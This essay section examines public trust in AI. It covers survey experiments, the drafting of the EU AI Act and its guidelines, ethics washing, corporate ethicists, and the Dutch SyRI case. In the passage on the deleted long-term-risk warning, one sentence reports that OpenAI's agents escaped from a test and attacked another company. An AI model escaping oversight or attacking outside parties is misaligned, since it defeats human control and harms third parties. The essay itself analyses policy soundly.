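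*Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) describes one such experiment. People read about public tasks, in areas such as tax and welfare, that either human officials or AI would carry out. Some read only about the benefits of AI. Others also read that people might be unable to assess or challenge its decisions, or that the government might become dependent on it. Reading about the benefits alone raised people's trust in government but reduced their sense of control. Reading about the risks as well sharply reduced both. This suggests that difficulties like CK's in challenging her score reduce trust in an institution. The experiment shows that trust falls when people learn that a safeguard is missing, but it does not prove that adding one would restore trust.

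Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues surveyed 302 people in 2023 and found that a label certifying that auditors had approved an AI system increased people's trust in the system and their willingness to use it, especially when the stakes were high. The participants had only the label to judge by, so a label on a bad system would presumably have increased their trust just as much.

*Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* reviews earlier experiments and finds that keeping a human involved raised trust, while transparency had only small effects. It warns that these results may not apply widely. Americans also favoured human involvement when Quinnipiac asked them about medical scans. Told to suppose that an AI tool was proven to be more accurate than a human at reading scans, 81 per cent still wanted both to read theirs, and only 3 per cent wanted the AI alone. Brian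 O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, sees this as a lack of trust in AI. Patients may also want someone who can explain a mistake, which a human reader could do even without making the diagnosis more accurate.

*Public Expectations for Food and Drug Administration Approval*, a study of attitudes to AI diagnostic tools, suggests that FDA approval could make the public more comfortable with these tools. It also raises the possibility that trust affects how much oversight people ask for, but its data show only associations.

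New laws offer a better test of whether regulation changes public trust than a questionnaire alone. Pollsters could ask the same questions in Illinois and in neighbouring states before and after Illinois's audits of large AI developers begin in 2028. Few residents are likely to read the audits, though, so the law could make developers more careful without changing poll results.

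## How companies and governments use the language of trust

When polls show that few people trust AI, a company can improve its systems or persuade people to accept them as they are, and it can call either one "building trust". Critics argue that companies and governments often mean persuasion, and so win acceptance they have not earned.

One way to test the charge is to ask whether the speaker would still get what they want if people trusted a system that didn't deserve it. In a 2020 white paper quoted in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, the European Commission called lack of trust "a main factor holding back a broader uptake of AI". Undeserved trust raises uptake just as deserved trust does, at least until something goes wrong. Wanting uptake can be reasonable, because patients who refuse an accurate skin scanner may die of melanomas it would have found,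 but someone first has to establish that the scanner is accurate.

### Trust as "Nordic gold"

In *The problem with trust*, Krüger and Wilson (2022) examined the language of trust in more than 100 publications on AI and society: 65 journal articles, 29 government strategies and white papers, ten analyses from think tanks and non-governmental organisations, five opinion pieces and blog posts, and two consultancy reports. They concluded that writers increasingly treated trust as a resource, and less often as an expectation that someone will be reliable.

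One explanation for why governments talk about trust is that they need data. Machine learning systems are trained on large amounts of it, much of which comes from people using a service. People who distrust the service may stay away, so a government that wants the data needs public trust. The Nordic Council of Ministers wrote in 2017 that trust was "a type of gold" for its countries. Norway hoped in its AI strategy that trustworthy AI would be an advantage in global competition, and Germany expressed a similar hope in its own strategy about Europe's strict data protection.

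The German example only weakly supports the charge, since a company that wins customers by protecting their data has earned them. A 2017 report from the World Economic Forum supports it better. The report said that whether people are comfortable with AI "may already be moot", but also urged continued work on building trust in it. That trust would come too late to affect the decision to adopt AI.

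Krüger and Wilson say that their sample is selective and not strictly representative. They support their claim of a growing trend with quotations instead of counts by year, which shows that this language was common but not that it was spreading. The wording of a strategy also cannot show how a government behaves, because officials who call trust gold may still run strict inspections.

Some critics object to the words "overtrust" and "undertrust" because they think these words make trust sound like a quantity to be measured out. Careful researchers on trust calibration can answer this objection because they compare people's trust with a system's measured reliability. But the objection does apply to an agency that complains of undertrust without having tested the system.

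### A phrase that suits everyone

Bareis (2024) points out in *The trustification of AI* that the EU's rules on trustworthy AI never define trust. Bareis calls "trustworthy AI" an empty signifier, a term so vague that groups with opposing aims can all support it. A manufacturer can take it to mean robust software, and a civil rights lawyer can take it to mean software that respects people's rights. Their disagreement becomes clear when someone has to choose, for example, between a more accurate model and one that is easier to explain.

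According to Bareis, governments accompany the phrase with other promises. They describe an international AI race that every country must join, and present AI as a remedy for problems such as climate change and inequality. People who believe such promises may feel betrayed when AI falls short of them.

Bareis also cites campaign groups' figures that technology companies spent more than €97 million a year on lobbying EU institutions, and that most of the European Commission's meetings about the AI Act in 2023 were with industry lobbyists. Bareis gives the lobbyists' share as 86 per cent, but the accompanying count of 73 meetings out of 98 comes to 74 per cent. Either figure is a large majority, but a count of meetings does not show who persuaded whom. Bareis says that industry got a proposed fundamental rights assessment for general-purpose AI reduced to transparency rules, though the final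 Act also requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks.

### What the law may stop asking about companies

*The Legal Life of Trust* (Angel, 2026) argues that lawmakers used to want people to trust organisations and now want them to trust AI systems. Privacy scholars had proposed that companies holding personal data should owe their users a duty of loyalty, much as a lawyer owes one to a client, and social media platforms had "Trust & Safety" teams to deal with harmful content. The term "trustworthy AI" instead describes the system, and audits and benchmarks then measure how it performs.

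Angel thinks the law thereby fails to address the company's power and people's vulnerability to it. A regulator could test a credit-scoring program and find it accurate and unbiased without learning whether one firm rates almost everyone in the country, or what else the firm does with their data. Angel thinks people are vulnerable to monopoly, manipulation and damage to democracy as well as to technical errors.

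Laws on trustworthy AI still impose their duties on companies, because regulators cannot fine a program. Angel could reply that most of these duties concern the product, such as testing and documenting it. How much this focus weakens the law then depends on whether the new rules replace older ones. The AI Act did not replace EU data protection law, under which CK won her explanation from Dun & Bradstreet.

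### Metzinger's account from inside

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger helped write the EU's 2019 guidelines and criticised them within days of publication. *No red lines* (Klöver and Fanta, 2019) reports his account and those of other members of the expert group. Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, had the task of defining "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. They held workshops and drew up several red lines. Industry members then pressed the group to remove the term, and the final text referred to "concerns" and "tensions" instead.

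Of the 52 members, 26 came from companies or their lobbying associations, and only four were experts in ethics. Ursula Pachl, who represented European consumer organisations in the group, also described pressure from industry. The head of the lobbying association Digitaleurope, whom Pachl named as a leading opponent of the red lines, declined to comment, so the companies' side is missing.

At least one deletion came from academics in the group rather than industry. According to Klöver and Fanta, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi threatened to withdraw unless the group removed a section on long-term risks, which warned that AI systems might eventually become intelligent enough to act independently of people. Only a footnote remained. The warning looks less far-fetched now that OpenAI's agents have escaped from a test and attacked another company.

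Metzinger wrote that the story of trustworthy AI was really about developing future markets, with "ethics debates as elegant public decorations for a large-scale investment strategy". The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe* (2019) reprints this passage and his view that the guidelines were nevertheless the best in the world on the subject. In a 2021 interview with the German magazine Forschung & Lehre, he called Europe's basic idea exactly right and said that ethically trustworthy technology might help Europe compete with the United States and China. His criticism and praise are compatible if he objects to selling AI as trustworthy when it isn't.

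### Acceptable to whom?

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021. Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argue in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* that the proposal treated AI as trustworthy if its risks were acceptable. The proposal required a company to assess a high-risk system before selling it and judge any remaining risk acceptable. In most cases the company could make this assessment itself.

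The maker of a skin scanner might decide that missing five melanomas in every 100 is acceptable. The patients who bear that risk may disagree, and the proposal gave them no part in the decision. Laux and colleagues also argue that a system's developer and the institutions that use it must maintain its trustworthiness over time. A scanner that passed its assessment could become untrustworthy if a clinic used it on groups of patients it was never tested on.

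Studies have found that people who trust the bodies managing a risk are more likely to accept it, but it is unclear whether trust leads to acceptance or acceptance leads to trust. If trust comes first, a certificate issued under a European AI law will mostly reassure people who already trust European regulators, which limits how much new trust the law can create.

The final Act answers some of this criticism. Someone in CK's position can ask for an explanation of a decision based on a high-risk system and complain to a regulator. Companies must also keep monitoring their systems after selling them. But companies still assess most high-risk systems themselves. An amendment has also postponed the duties for high-risk systems, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties covering credit scoring now start in December 2027.

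### From guidelines to binding law

Defenders of the term can point out that the guidelines led to a law. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) describes them as the backbone of the Act's approach to trustworthiness. Nathalie Smuha, who coordinated the expert group's work for the Commission, and her co-author Anna Morandini consider the move from guidelines to law an important milestone, though they also discuss the proposal's pitfalls. *Legal Provocations for HCI* (2022) notes that under the proposed Act, trustworthiness would no longer be a matter of personal or professional opinion.

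Ho and Caals (2024), in *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment*, defend the Act as an infrastructure for trust. Its requirements serve as proxies for trustworthiness, which is harder to check directly. For example, a hospital that cannot tell whether a developer is honest can still ask whether the developer completed the required assessment. These proxies resemble the indirect evidence that Onora O'Neill wants institutions to provide, and they have the same weakness, since a dishonest developer may complete the paperwork too.

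Several of the red lines that disappeared from the guidelines came back in the Act, in weaker forms.

| What Metzinger and Bergmann wanted to rule out | What the AI Act does |
|---|---|
| Research on autonomous weapons | Exempts systems used only for military purposes |
| Scoring citizens | Bans social scoring that leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment, but allows ordinary credit scoring |
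| Identifying people automatically by their faces | Bans live use by police in public places, with exceptions for serious crimes and threats |
| AI that conceals what it is | Requires chatbots to tell people they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious |

A company that breaks one of the bans risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. So the guidelines did not prevent regulation, although Metzinger had feared they would. They may have delayed it, because the expert group suspended its discussion of legislation in November 2018 to finish them. It is hard to know how much the shared term "trustworthy AI" contributed to the regulation. The US standards agency NIST published its own voluntary framework for trustworthy AI in 2023.

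### Ethicists on the payroll

Ethics staff inside companies have less freedom than Metzinger, who had a university post and could attack the guidelines in a newspaper. For *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) interviewed 17 people at technology companies that had more than 1,000 employees and were based in California or had sizeable offices there. Fifteen had some responsibility for ethics in their jobs. Metcalf and colleagues call such people "ethics owners", because in corporate jargon the owner of a project answers for it across departments. Most had trained in computer science.

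One ethics owner gave conference talks, ran workshops, reviewed products, and had turned the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into a practical guide for rejecting customers. Nearly all said that their roles existed mainly because of pressure from outside the company. But their colleagues were rewarded for launching products and raising revenue, and ethics owners struggled to get ethics counted in annual reviews. One said that ethics "never makes you money" but can save a company a lot of it. That argument works when a harm could cause a scandal or a lawsuit, but it is much less useful for protecting someone like CK, whose complaint would not normally worry a large company.

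Metcalf and colleagues found that ethics owners often shared the assumptions of the companies they were trying to change. They tended to believe that talented engineers can judge ethical problems, that technical tools can solve them, and that the market limits what a company can afford to do. These beliefs often lead to a checklist, which can make the work on ethics look finished. Staff may also come to accept small lapses as normal, as NASA engineers and managers did before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986.

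These were a few people in one industry in 2019. Companies rarely publicise the products they decide not to launch, so outsiders hear about the failures of ethics staff more often than about their successes.

Some philosophers now work for the companies that build AI. Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith, who led the writing of Claude's constitution in 2026, are employed by Anthropic. They probably have more influence over an AI system than someone with a checklist, and outsiders can criticise the published document. But Anthropic pays the two philosophers and decides how to use their work. Companies can also close ethics teams. Microsoft closed its Ethics and Society team in 2023, though it kept a separate office for responsible AI. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in 2026 may make other employees more cautious, whatever the reason for it.

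Governments do not have to listen to their advisers. In 2020, two ethicists from the EU's expert group complained in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background, that the Commission had ignored its own experts. Critics also object to companies funding AI ethics at universities. Facebook paid for an AI ethics institute in Munich, and Tafani, in *What's wrong with AI ethics narratives*, calls such funding an obvious conflict of interest. According to Times Higher Education, Metzinger told university leaders that technology firms funded academic ethics to stall regulation.

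### Ethics washing and ethics bashing

Ethics washing is the use of apparent ethical concern to avoid changing one's conduct or to fend off laws that would require a change. Metzinger stresses the second purpose, arguing that a company takes part in a long ethical debate because legislators may wait until it ends. Harcourt (2026), in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, stresses empty reassurance, which he compares to a clean bill of health from a dishonest doctor. Either can occur without the other. For example, a company could improve its products while lobbying against any law on them.

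Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, accepts that ethics washing is common but thinks many of its critics wrongly equate ethics with advisory boards and corporate principles. These critics then dismiss moral philosophy as a public relations tool, a substitute for politics or an ivory-tower pastime. Bietti calls this dismissal "ethics bashing". For Bietti, moral philosophy is a way to examine any practice, including a company's ethics board, and to compare policies.

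Bietti is right that misusing moral argument does not discredit it. People who accuse a company of ethics washing are themselves making a moral argument, that it is wrong to deceive the public. But this is a defence of moral reasoning, not of the institutions that claim to practise it, and a badly designed ethics board is still useless.

Harcourt also warns critics against "us-washing", which is blaming AI for treating human beings as instruments while overlooking how often they do so themselves. He recalls a notice on a station cash register that told staff to smile when giving change, and sees a chatbot's scripted sympathy as continuing the same habit. This is a fair point about people who buy and use chatbots, but it has less force for CK, who did nothing to encourage the system that scored her.

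### Does an ethicist have to be independent?

Company funding does not make an ethicist's argument any worse, because readers can examine its premises themselves. But the public also relies on ethicists for things it cannot check, such as whether they saw all the test results or left out an awkward finding. In that role an ethicist is more like an auditor, so independence matters much more.

Research in medicine gives some reason to worry that funding distorts work in ethics. In a 2017 review for Cochrane, a network that evaluates medical evidence, Andreas Lundh and colleagues found that studies of drugs and devices were about a third more likely to reach favourable conclusions if the manufacturer had sponsored them. Funding may distort ethics less, because readers can check a philosophical argument more easily than a drug trial, but they cannot easily see which questions a funded ethicist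 decided not to ask.

Critics who are completely independent of an institution know less about it. Metzinger could describe the deletion of the red lines only because he had been in the group. Shannon Vallor, who in 2017 called on companies to earn the public's trust, later worked with Google as an AI ethicist and may have learned things there that she could not have learned at a university. Universities have such ties too. Harcourt directs Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, which was founded with help from a gift from Stephen Schwarzman, whose investment firm Blackstone owns data centres. These ties do not show that Vallor or Harcourt has softened a conclusion.

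The public can learn more from an ethicist's working conditions than from the employer's name. An ethicist who can publish without permission, and whom the company cannot easily fire, has less reason to stay silent. A record of publishing unwelcome findings is even better evidence that an ethicist will speak openly.

### When distrust is useful

Distrust can protect people, even though low trust in AI looks like a problem to anyone who wants more people to use it. Duenas-Cid and Calzati (2023), in *Dis/Trust and data-driven technologies*, treat distrust as more than a lack of trust. Someone who distrusts a company expects harm from it and therefore watches it. They cite the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who held that trust needs some "institutionalized distrust" to stay healthy. Courts, audits and rights of appeal exist because people in power may abuse it.

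Distrust is justified when an organisation has broken its commitments or hides evidence people need to judge it. It is also reasonable when the organisation gains from a decision that leaves someone else worse off. Amrute, Caplan and colleagues observe in *Trust Issues* (2025) that AI systems often have to prove useful to the institutions that deploy them, but not trustworthy to the people they affect.

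A Dutch case shows how distrust can lead to better oversight. The government used a system called SyRI in poorer neighbourhoods to combine people's records from different agencies and flag those who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. Civil rights groups, a trade union and two well-known writers sued the state. The government would not disclose how the system assessed risk, arguing that fraudsters could then adapt. In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, partly because nobody outside the government could verify how the system worked. The government did not appeal, and stopped using SyRI.

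The people who distrusted SyRI had a specific complaint, and a court could act on it. Bareis warns that distrust does lasting damage when it spreads to "the system" or "the elites" in general, because no specific reform can then address it. Distrust can also be mistaken. Duenas-Cid and Calzati note that a few pieces of information can be enough to create it, so a patient who reads about one missed melanoma may refuse a scan that would have found her own.

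A single victory does not settle the matter either. In 2024 the Dutch parliament passed a law, which opponents had nicknamed "Super SyRI", that lets public bodies, and in some cases private companies, pool personal data to detect fraud and organised crime.
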